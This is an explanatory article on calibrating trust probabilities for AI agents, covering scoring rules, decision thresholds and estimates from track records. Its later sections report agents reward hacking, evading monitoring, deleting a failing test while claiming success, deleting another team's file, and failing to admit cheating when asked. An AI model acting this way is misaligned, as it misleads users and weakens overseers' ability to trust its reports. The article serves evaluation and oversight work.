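# Probabilistic Trust Calibration for AI Agents: Estimating, Training and Testing

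## What a calibrated trust probability is

Probabilistic trust calibration means estimating how likely an AI agent is to do a job properly, and making sure the estimates match what then happens. Each estimate is a trust probability, the estimated chance that a named agent will behave as required in a specified event. An example is "This coding agent will fix this bug, and the project's tests will pass, with probability 0.9." Nobody can check one such statement alone, because 0.9 allows for both success and failure, but a large number of them can be checked together. Trust probabilities are calibrated if the tasks given 0.9 turn out well about nine times in ten, the tasks given 0.4 about four times in ten, and so on along the scale. Someone deciding whether to let an agent work alone, or whether to pay a person to check it, can then rely on the numbers as stated.

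An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to results. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue text. In an agent, the model also writes commands and reads their results. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) write it as a starting state followed by alternating actions and observations, with a separate variable Y that equals 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. Y depends only on whether the task succeeded, so if an agent runs a wrong command, reads the error message and goes on to complete the task, Y is still 1.

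Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward signal), and training adjusts the model so that behaviour with high rewards becomes more common. A reward grades an attempt rather than forecasting it, so it is not a trust probability, though the two are easy to confuse because both are numbers attached to an agent's behaviour. A reward of 0.9 need not correspond to any frequency.

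### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In this field, trust is someone's estimate of how an agent will behave. Trustworthiness is how the agent actually behaves, and reliance is whether people hand over the task, supervise the agent, or do the task themselves.

Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, formally define x's trust in y as x's belief about y's trustworthiness. In their driving example, x over-trusts by letting y drive when y lacks the skill, which may lead to a crash, and under-trusts by refusing to let y drive when y drives well, which means x has to walk. They add that trustworthiness can depend on who is doing the trusting, because benevolence is always towards someone. A trust probability is a belief of this kind about a single event, expressed as a number.

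Trust and reliance can differ. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See that much later work builds on, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that also depends on workload, the operator's self-confidence and whether switching the machine on is worth the effort. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts highly but relied on them little, apparently because an AI system was easier to reach and let them ask anonymously.

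Researchers studying people's trust in machines used the phrase "calibrated trust" before anyone applied it to probabilities for AI agents. Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's capabilities. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a malfunctioning navigation system too much and left it in charge for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators had too little trust in controllers that could have helped them, and rejected them. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) similarly calls trust calibrated when its level matches the system's actual trustworthiness in a given scenario. In practice, researchers often study behaviour. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) reports that the typical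 experiment varies how trustworthy an AI tool is and measures how far its users rely on it. In this research, "calibrated trust" therefore usually means reliance that matches the machine's capability.

Statistical calibration is a different quantity because it compares a stated probability with an observed frequency. These share a scale, so we can subtract one from the other. We can't directly compare a trust score of 5 on a seven-point questionnaire with a success rate in this way. Liebherr and colleagues report that the most common method of assessing trust calibration compares people's trust in a better system with their trust in a worse one. This can show that trust moves in the right direction, but not whether people trust the worse system too much.

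A calibrated trust probability does not guarantee appropriate reliance. A manager can have a perfectly calibrated trust probability of 0.6 and still delegate every task. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and argue that measuring trust, or agreement with the AI, does not show whether people relied on it appropriately. A user who accepts everything from an accurate system will get good results without distinguishing good advice from bad.

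Both kinds of calibration need an outcome that someone can judge, and Benk and Sokol think researchers studying calibrated trust have often forgotten this. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in fog with a storm coming. A decision tool recommends the left path as the shorter one, and it is, but the path has no trees, and the hiker slips in the rain and suffers a head injury. A trust probability applies only to the event it is defined for, so the probability that the left path is shorter could be perfectly calibrated and the walk could still go badly, because the hiker cared about more than length.

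### Calibration and discrimination

From here on, "calibrated" has its statistical meaning. The stated probability is p, and the outcome Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The probabilities are calibrated if, for every value of p in use, cases assigned that value succeed a fraction p of the time: Pr(Y = 1 | p) = p. Weather forecasters, who worked out most of this theory, call this property reliability.

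Someone who knows only the base rate, the overall frequency of success, can be perfectly calibrated by stating it for every task, but those forecasts don't help anyone choose among tasks. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) warns more generally that reliable forecasts are not hard to produce if they don't have to be informative.

Estimates also need discrimination, the ability to rank successes above failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn success had a higher stated probability than a randomly drawn failure, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged, and it therefore gives no information about calibration.

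The common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups forecasts into bins of similar probability and averages the absolute gap between each bin's mean stated probability and its success rate, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it. ECE depends on how the bins are drawn and is biased in small samples. A cruder measure, the signed gap, is the mean stated probability minus the overall success rate. It is positive when the forecaster is overconfident on average, but it can be zero when overconfidence on some tasks cancels underconfidence on others.

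### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and forecasters cannot expect to improve it by stating something other than their honest belief. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), complaining that existing scores tempted forecasters into "hedging", since it was often easier to analyse the scoring system than the weather. In its modern form for yes-or-no outcomes, the score is the mean of (p − Y)², the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better.

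The proof that honesty pays takes one line of algebra. Suppose the true chance of success is q and the forecaster states p. With probability q the task succeeds and the loss is (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it fails and the loss is p². The expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term on the right does not contain p, so the forecaster cannot change it. The first is a square, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The expected loss is therefore smallest only when the forecaster reports the true probability. Forecasters who report only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them increase their own expected loss.

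A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. As a loss, the logarithmic score is −ln p when the task succeeds and −ln(1 − p) when it fails. The two scores differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If an agent fails a task after a forecast of 0.99, the Brier loss is 0.98 and the logarithmic loss is 4.6. If the forecast was 0.9999, the Brier loss barely rises, but the logarithmic loss doubles to 9.2, and it would be infinite for a forecast of exactly 1.

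Some natural-looking alternatives fail to make the honest forecast the single best one. Suppose the loss is the absolute difference |p − Y| and the true chance is 0.7. An honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but a forecast of 1.0 has an expected loss of only 0.3, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. Plain accuracy, which predicts success whenever p is above one half and counts the hits, is proper but not strictly proper, because with a true chance of 0.7, forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 score the same. Training on a reward built from a forecast score would push the agent towards whatever the score favours.

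### Three forecasters, one hundred tasks

An agent attempted 100 tasks and succeeded at 70. Three forecasters had each given a probability of success for every task beforehand. Forecaster A said 0.7 every time. Forecaster B said 0.9 on 60 tasks, of which 54 succeeded, and 0.4 on the other 40, of which 16 succeeded. Forecaster C split the tasks as B did but said 0.95 on the 60 and 0.7 on the 40.

| Forecaster | Signed gap | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Logarithmic loss |
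|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.464 |
| C | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.1875 | 0.553 |

B's Brier losses are 54 of 0.01 and 6 of 0.81 in the first group, and 16 of 0.36 and 24 of 0.16 in the second. They total 15, or 0.15 per task. A and B have the same ECE, and B and C have the same AUROC, but the Brier and logarithmic scores both rank all three in the order B, C, A.

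A's score matches an example in Brier's paper, where it rained on 3 of 10 occasions and a constant forecast of 0.3 would score 0.42. That is twice A's 0.21 only because Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain".

The Brier score alone does not show what went wrong with A or C. For that there is a decomposition which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 and which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, restates and proves more simply:

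Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability and resolution are computed from tasks grouped by stated probability. Reliability is the average squared distance between each group's stated probability and its success rate, weighted by group size. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's success rate and the overall base rate, weighted the same way, so it grows as the forecaster sorts tasks into groups whose success rates differ more. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and no forecaster can change it.

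A has one group, whose stated probability and success rate are both 0.7. Its reliability is 0, so it is calibrated, but its resolution is also 0, so it is uninformative. Its score therefore equals the uncertainty.

B's stated probabilities also equal the success rates, so reliability is again 0. Resolution is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.06, which brings the score down to 0.15.

C has the same resolution as B because it sorts the tasks the same way. Its reliability term is 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.0375, so its Brier score is 0.0375 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.1875. Nearly all of the reliability term comes from the 40 hard tasks, where C's probability was 0.7 but the agent's success rate was 0.4. Someone who delegates every task with a probability of at least 0.6 would delegate all 100 tasks using C's probabilities, and 30 would fail. With B's probabilities, they would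 delegate 60 tasks, and 6 would fail.

Siegert shows that the three terms are also differences between Brier scores, and the example contains all the forecasts needed to calculate them. Replacing each of C's probabilities with the success rate of its group gives B. Reliability is how much this correction would lower C's Brier score, which is 0.1875 − 0.15 = 0.0375. Resolution is how much lower the corrected forecast's score is than that of A, which always uses the base rate (0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06). C can therefore be corrected if there are enough past outcomes to estimate the two success rates. Relabelling A's single probability could not produce B, because A has the same probability for every task.

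Real forecasters often resemble C. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, but it followed only half of the forecasts of 80 percent or more. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

Comparing Brier scores across different sets of tasks needs more care, because the uncertainty term changes with the base rate. For an agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time, a constant forecast of 0.95 already scores 0.0475, so 0.06 is a poor score on that agent's tasks, even though B's 0.15 is good on its own tasks. One remedy is a skill score, which measures the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. With A as the reference, B has a skill of 0.29 and C of 0.11. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper even when the underlying score is, although for the Brier version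 the gain from gaming it becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Siegert notes that the base rate is often too easy to beat as a reference when the outcomes follow a trend that anyone could have used.

Even B's probability for a single task can be refined. Suppose the agent always completes 30 of the 60 tasks that B puts at 0.9, and completes each of the other 30 with probability 0.8, succeeding on 24 of them. That still gives 54 successes out of 60. A fourth forecaster who could tell the two groups apart would give 1.0 to the first and 0.8 to the second, would be just as calibrated as B, and would score 0.144. A task in the second group could then get 0.7 from A, 0.9 from B and 0.8 from the fourth forecaster, all of them calibrated. Each number is the success rate of a different group of tasks, and calibration alone does not determine which group to use.

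## Choosing the decision, the event and the outcome label

A trust probability is worth having when it can change what someone does, so the decision comes first. In the simplest case an agent has finished a piece of work, and its user either accepts the work unchecked or pays for a check. Suppose that a check costs C and catches every error, and that an unnoticed error costs L. If the work is right with probability p, accepting it unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Checking costs C whether or not there is an error. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p)L is less than C, which means

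p > 1 − C/L.

If checking an agent's work costs $5 and an error costs $20, the user should accept the work unchecked when its trust probability is above 0.75. If an error costs $200, the threshold rises to 0.975. An agent that gets 90 percent of its tasks right can therefore work unchecked when an error costs $20, but not when it costs $200.

Overconfidence leads to a worse decision when it raises the estimate above the user's threshold for accepting work unchecked. Suppose a forecaster gives an agent 0.98 when its true success rate is 0.90, and checking costs 5 per task. If an error costs 200, the threshold is 0.975, so the user accepts the work, expecting to lose 4 per task, but loses 20 on average. That is 15 more than checking would have cost. If an error costs 20, the threshold is 0.75, so the user would accept the work at either 0.98 or 0.90, and the overestimate causes no loss. Calibration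 therefore matters most near the user's threshold, and a small ECE over the whole scale is weak evidence of good calibration around 0.975.

A real check catches only a fraction s of errors, which lowers the threshold to 1 − C/(sL). When an error costs 200, a reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors lowers the threshold only slightly, to 0.969. A reviewer who catches 25 percent lowers it to 0.90, because above that level the review costs more than it saves.

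In 1970 C. K. Chow published a similar rule for pattern-recognition machines, under which the machine declines to classify an item if the probability of its best guess is too low. The cut-off depends on the costs of errors and rejections, and with the costs used here it is again 1 − C/L. Lin and colleagues point out that, under Chow's assumptions, comparing a calibrated risk estimate with a threshold is the best policy for a single-step decision.

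Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to rejecting a case. In learning to defer, a rejected case goes to another expert, who may also err, so the routing rule is trained on an objective that includes the expert's error rate. Suppose having a person redo a task adds a loss of 5, an error adds a loss of 200, and the agent has a 0.90 chance of success, for an expected loss of 20. If the person errs on 2 percent of such tasks, handing the task over has an expected loss of 5 + 4 = 9, and the user should hand it over. If the person errs on 10 percent, the expected loss of handing over is 5 + 20 = 25, and the agent should keep the task. The agent's trust probability is the same in both cases, so the user also needs a trust probability for the person to make the decision.

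### Whether stepping in would help

When an agent is working on a long task, the decision is instead whether to interrupt it. Suppose two attempts each have a 40 percent chance of failing, a failure again loses 200, and an interruption loses 5. In the first attempt, the agent has opened the wrong file but changed nothing, and pointing it to the right file would cut the chance of failure to 10 percent. Interrupting therefore reduces the expected loss from failure by 0.3 × 200 = 60, a net gain of 55 after subtracting the loss from the interruption. In the second, the agent has already sent an email, and there is a 40 percent chance that it went to the wrong person. Interrupting now can't change the outcome, so it only loses 5. A perfectly calibrated trust probability is 0.6 for both attempts, so it can't be used on its own to decide which one to interrupt.

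Lin and colleagues, who contrast a wrongly opened file with a misdirected email in the same way, adopt a quantity called the intervention advantage:

A = E[U | intervene, history] − E[U | continue, history].

U is the utility of the outcome, and the history is everything that has happened in the attempt so far. A trust probability concerns only the second term. The first term is harder to estimate because nobody can observe the same attempt both with and without the interruption. Lin and colleagues note that the field has no standard estimators or benchmarks for the difference.

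Averages over many attempts are easier to get. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) uses two rates. The recovery rate r is the share of failing attempts that the intervention rescues, and the disruption rate d is the share of succeeding attempts that it spoils. If a fraction f of attempts would fail without help, intervening rescues fr of all attempts and spoils (1 − f)d, so it helps on balance only if

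f > d/(r + d).

With r = 0.3 and d = 0.1, the threshold is 0.25. Intervening in every attempt by an agent that fails 20 percent of the time would rescue 6 attempts in 100 and spoil 8. When d exceeds r, the threshold is above one half, and the paper recommends running the agent twice and selecting the better result instead. It also warns against intervening at the first or second step, where most of the damage to otherwise successful agents occurred.

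The paper proposes measuring both rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the intervention, but that is a small sample for this purpose. If the agent fails on 20 of 100 tasks, those 20 are the only evidence about r, and a measured r of 0.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. Even if d were known to be exactly 0.1, the threshold could lie anywhere between 0.17 and 0.5. The paper asks for a safety margin, which has to be wide with a pilot of this size.

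### When a ranking is enough

Some decisions need only a ranking of the tasks, not probabilities. A team with time to review 40 of an agent's 100 tasks should review the 40 most likely to be wrong. Forecasters B and C in the previous section ranked the tasks identically, so the team would review the same 40 with either one, even though Forecaster C was badly overconfident about them.

The two forecasters lead to different costs when the user has to decide which tasks to check. If a check costs 5 and an error costs 15, checking is worthwhile when the probability of success is below two thirds. Forecaster B gives the 40 hard tasks a probability of 0.4, so the user checks them all, at a total cost of 200. Forecaster C gives them 0.7, so the user accepts them all without checking, and the 24 that fail cost 360.

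Even with a fixed review budget, a reviewer needs accurate probabilities, not just their order, if some errors cause larger losses than others. A task with a 0.9 chance of success and a possible loss of 100 has an expected loss of 10, while a task with a 0.6 chance and a possible loss of 20 has an expected loss of 8. The reviewer should therefore check the first task, even though it is more likely to succeed. If a forecaster inflated 0.9 to 0.95, the two probabilities would stay in the right order, but the first task's estimated loss would fall to 5 and the reviewer would check the second task instead.

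Vashistha and Farahi (2024), in *U-Trustworthy Models*, make a broader case for ranking and argue that a model need not be calibrated to be trustworthy. They start from the philosophical view that trusting someone to do X requires at least that they are competent at X, and they take X to be making yes-or-no decisions that maximise a utility function. They call a predictive model U-trustworthy for a class of utility functions if no other model could achieve a higher expected utility under any function in the class, with each model using its own best cut-off.

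Their main theorem is about properly ranked models, which put cases in the same order as the true probabilities would. Whenever the best policy is to say yes above some cut-off, every properly ranked model is U-trustworthy, no matter how wrong its probabilities are. This is because distorting the true probabilities without changing their order moves the best cut-off but keeps the same cases above it.

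They also argue that calibration does not make a model competent. They simulated 400 data sets of 15,000 cases and compared the true probabilities with two models, one that ranked cases correctly but was miscalibrated and one that was calibrated but deliberately poor at ranking. The miscalibrated model reached about the same maximum utility as the true probabilities, while the calibrated one consistently fell short. Forecaster A, who said 0.7 every time, is a small example of the same problem.

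Calibration is clearly not sufficient. Whether it is necessary depends on how the user gets the cut-off. Vashistha and Farahi derive a formula for the cut-off from the costs, which gives 1 − C/L for the checking decision, but the formula applies to the true probabilities. For models that don't output the true probabilities, they try a range of cut-offs on cases with known outcomes and keep the best.

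If Forecaster B's probabilities were all halved, to 0.45 and 0.2, a user who applies the two-thirds threshold would check all 100 tasks, at a total cost of 500 instead of the original 290. A user with a stock of past outcomes could find that a cut-off between 0.2 and 0.45 restores the 290. Finding that cut-off amounts to recalibrating at one point on the scale, and the user must repeat the search whenever the costs change. A user with plenty of local outcomes and stable costs can therefore do without calibration, but someone who receives a probability from elsewhere and has only their own costs to compare it with needs it to be calibrated. Vashistha and Farahi themselves exclude problems that require an unbiased risk estimate.

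Their advice to choose between models by AUROC goes further than the theorem, which covers only perfect rankings. AUROC averages over all cut-offs, so the model with the higher AUROC can still be worse at the cut-off a user needs. In their test on predicting which American households own their homes, a random forest had a higher AUROC than logistic regression (0.797 against 0.788) but a worse Brier score (0.182 against 0.177). The random forest also had a higher maximum utility (0.744 against 0.739), but each utility figure has an uncertainty of 0.004, so the result only slightly supports choosing by AUROC.

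### The events that "trust" can name

After the decision, the next choice is the event. An agent can complete its task, follow its rules, report honestly on what it did, or avoid severe harm without doing the others. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) holds that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. Its definition of failure includes policy violations, unauthorised actions and privacy breaches as well as wrong outputs. The paper also counts a system's behaviour as reliable when the system detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a person, although the same attempt is a failure if the event is task completion.

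Honest reporting and rule-keeping are separate events, each with its own frequency. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found severe misrepresentation of success and severe evasion of monitoring in about 2 percent each. One agent, assigned to convert a set of tests, deleted one that kept failing, noted the deletion in its private reasoning, and told the user it had converted the tests.

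Severe harm is the event whose probability is hardest to estimate. If the harm is a loss of 10,000 and a check is a loss of 5, the threshold is 0.9995, which allows one failure in 2,000 attempts. Incident reports are little help in estimating such a rate. Pan and colleagues observe that these reports describe failures but omit the number of attempts, so they use them to classify causes and do not calculate rates.

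If an agent completes the task with probability 0.9 and follows the rules with probability 0.95, the probability that it does both can be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.90, depending on how often the two failures coincide, so the two probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Expected losses are easier to combine because they add up even when failures overlap. Suppose an incomplete task costs 20 and a broken rule costs 200. The expected losses are 0.1 × 20 = 2 and 0.05 × 200 = 10, and their total of 12 justifies a check that costs 5 and catches both kinds of failure. The expected loss from incomplete tasks alone would not justify the check.

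Rates of cheating now differ so much between models that leaving them out can change the decision. Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, where an agent satisfies a task's checks while violating its intent. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The last column below shows the expected loss per run if each cheat went unnoticed and caused a loss of 200.

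| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 8.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 16.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% | 37.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 101.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | 125.6 |

With checks at 5, only the two OpenAI models in the table fall on the "accept" side. Claude Opus 5.5 falls on the other side, but less clearly than the table suggests, because its confidence interval, which Faisal gives as 1.2 to 7.8 percent, includes the break-even rate of 2.5 percent. The scenarios are Gray Swan's own and not a sample of any particular user's work, so these rates are only a starting point for a trust probability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which uses another set of tasks with tempting shortcuts, reports rates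 from 0 to 13.9 percent across 13 models.

A success rate can't replace any of this. A task the agent passed by cheating may be recorded as a success. Suppose two agents each pass the tests on 80 of 100 tasks, but one cheated on 1 task and the other on 19. The second agent may have passed as few as 61 honestly. In other cases the agent achieves its goal but causes harm elsewhere. Faisal describes an agent that Gray Swan asked to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that several teams reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

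More capable models do not reliably cheat less, either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests where a model must find a hidden string by hacking into a simulated system, within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend as capability rose. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* by the Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026). AISI attributes the differences largely to how developers trained each model.

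One kind of bad behaviour is also a poor predictor of another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Someone worried about attackers would rank the same models differently from someone worried about cheating. A Princeton group's reliability measures (discussed again under single tasks) also separate safety from consistency.

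### Why intentions have no outcome label

When people say they trust an agent, they often also mean that it is well-intentioned. Centeio Jorge and colleagues count benevolence as part of trustworthiness. But a probability of 0.9 that an agent means well can't be calibrated or miscalibrated, because no later event settles whether the agent meant well.

AISI's work shows that models' answers about their own behaviour and their written reasoning are unreliable evidence of cheating. AISI labels an action as cheating if it was out of scope or against the rules; the label does not imply deceptive intent. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models did not consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but described it as permitted, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding. The models' written reasoning often contained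 nothing about the cheating, though in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

A forecaster can replace a prediction about an agent's intentions with one about behaviour that someone can check, although this leaves out part of what people care about. For example, "the agent will not deceive the user" can become "the agent will not claim in its final report that a test passed when the log records a failure." If the forecaster suspects that the agent behaves well only when observed, they can compare its behaviour in runs with and without signs of monitoring.

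### Labels from imperfect judges

Even a well-defined event needs someone or something to decide whether it happened, and that judge makes mistakes. Suppose 30 percent of an agent's attempts truly succeed, and the judge passes 95 percent of good work and 10 percent of bad work. The recorded success rate is

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.285 + 0.07 = 0.355.

A forecaster fitted to these labels will estimate 0.355 and look perfectly calibrated in any test that uses the same judge, but its signed gap from the true rate is +0.055.

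The error doesn't always run in this direction. With this judge, a true rate q produces a recorded rate of 0.10 + 0.85q. The two are equal when q is two thirds. Below that, the recorded rate is too high, and above it, too low:

| True success rate | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded success rate | 0.185 | 0.355 | 0.67 | 0.865 | 0.933 |

The compression at the top matters when errors are serious. Even a flawless agent would have a recorded rate of only 0.95, so no agent could exceed the 0.975 threshold on this judge's labels. The compression also distorts comparisons between forecasters. Forecaster B's forecasts of 0.9 and 0.4 were exactly right, but the recorded rates for those groups would be 0.865 and 0.44. B would seem overconfident about the easy tasks and underconfident about the hard ones.

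If we know the judge's error rates, we can recover the true rate by subtracting 0.10 from the recorded rate and dividing by 0.85, which turns 0.355 back into 0.30. The result is sensitive to those error rates. If the judge passes 5 percent of bad work, the true rate is 0.34, and if it passes 15 percent, the true rate is 0.26. A more direct method is to have careful reviewers re-examine a random sample of the passes and another of the failures. In the example, they would find that 80 percent of the passes and 2 percent of the failures were good work. Weighting these percentages by the recorded shares of passes and failures again gives 0.30. Correcting training rewards for the same kind of error is a separate problem that belongs with the weighting of rewards.

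A judge's error rates on one agent can't be applied to another without fresh evidence, because an agent that cheats produces the kind of bad work most likely to pass. The US standards institute NIST searched old evaluation records for agents that had solved tasks using information they were not supposed to have. Human reviewers confirmed each case of successful cheating that NIST reported, which removes false alarms, but the search tool may have missed other cases. AISI likewise treats the rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds.

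Researchers have begun to test the judges. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses programming tasks that are easy to cheat on to compare three detectors with human review: a language model acting as judge, extra tests hidden from the agent, and a check for edits to the test files. The language model was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a judge by planting shortcuts in the tasks and automatically detecting when an agent takes one. This gives dependable labels for the planted shortcuts, but an agent may also find one that nobody planted. Ambiguous cases remain hard because, if careful reviewers disagree about whether deleting a test was a reasonable simplification or a cheat, there is no agreed label from which to calculate a judge's error rate.

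## Estimating trust from an agent's track record

The simplest evidence about an agent is how often it has succeeded before. But the raw share of successes is a poor trust probability when the record is short, because an agent that succeeded in its only attempt would get 1.0. The usual remedy is to keep a probability distribution over the agent's unknown true success rate, r, and update the distribution after each outcome.

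The Beta distribution makes the arithmetic easy. Its density at r is proportional to rᵃ⁻¹(1 − r)ᵇ⁻¹, where a and b act like counts of successes and failures. The probability that an agent with true success rate r produces s successes and f failures is proportional to rˢ(1 − r)ᶠ. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the two expressions gives another Beta distribution, with s added to a and f added to b. The trust probability is the mean of this new distribution, (a + s)/(a + b + s + f), which is the probability that the next attempt succeeds.

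Suppose the user starts from Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 18 successes and 2 failures, the distribution is Beta(19, 3). Its mean is 19/22, or about 0.864, and its middle 95 percent runs from 0.70 to 0.97.

A sceptical user might start from Beta(5, 5), which puts the success rate between 0.21 and 0.79 with 95 percent probability. The same record then gives Beta(23, 7), with a mean of 0.767 and a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 0.90. The difference between the two estimates shrinks as evidence accumulates. After 180 successes and 20 failures, the means are 0.896 and 0.881.

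Which of the two is calibrated depends on the pool of agents the user picked from. If true success rates in that pool are spread evenly from 0 to 1, agents with a record of 18 out of 20 will succeed in 86.4 percent of their next attempts. If most agents in the pool are mediocre, more of those with good records were lucky, and they will succeed less often than that. The prior therefore describes the success rates of a reference class, and the user can estimate it from the records of similar agents. If their success rates have mean m and standard deviation d, the matching Beta prior has a + b = m(1 − m)/d² − 1. A mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.163 give a + b = 5, or Beta(4, 1).

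### Cautious bounds

Some systems report a lower bound on the success rate instead of a mean. The best known is the Wilson bound, the lowest true rate at which the observed record would be no more than z standard deviations better than expected. With observed success share p̂ over n attempts, it is

[p̂ + z²/2n − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 18 successes in 20 attempts and the customary z = 1.96, this is (0.900 + 0.096 − 0.163)/1.192 = 0.70.

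*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) uses the Wilson bound in software that settles contradictions between agents writing to the same memory. The software's ordinary trust score is the share of an agent's past claims that proved correct, and it uses the bound only for high-stakes decisions.

The bound is a reasonable gate, but it isn't a calibrated probability. Under the uniform prior, agents with a record of 18 out of 20 go on to succeed 86 percent of the time, so a forecaster who states 0.70 has a signed gap of −0.16. The size of the error also depends on the length of the record. All four agents below have succeeded in 90 percent of their attempts:

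| Record | Beta mean, uniform prior | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

With checks at $5 and errors at $20, the threshold is again 0.75. The expected loss from accepting the next task depends only on the mean of the distribution. For the agent with 18 successes, this loss is 0.136 × $20 = $2.73, which is less than the price of a check, so the user should accept. A user who compares the Wilson bound with the threshold would check instead and overpay by $2.27 per task on average. The width of the distribution matters for other decisions, such as whether to run more trials before granting an agent access that is hard to take back.

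### What a clean record shows

Caution is needed more often when an agent has never failed. If its failure rate is f, the probability of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for f gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate of about 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is still about 1 percent.

The severe harm in the earlier example had a limit of one failure in 2,000 attempts. To bring the bound down to that limit, the user would need about 6,000 runs without a failure, or about 9,500 runs if one of them failed.

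The Beta mean looks more encouraging, but after a clean record it depends heavily on the prior. With 300 clean runs, a uniform prior gives a failure probability of 1/302, or 0.33 percent, while a prior worth one failure in 1,000 runs gives 1/1,300, or 0.08 percent. Choosing between these estimates requires outside knowledge of how often such agents fail.

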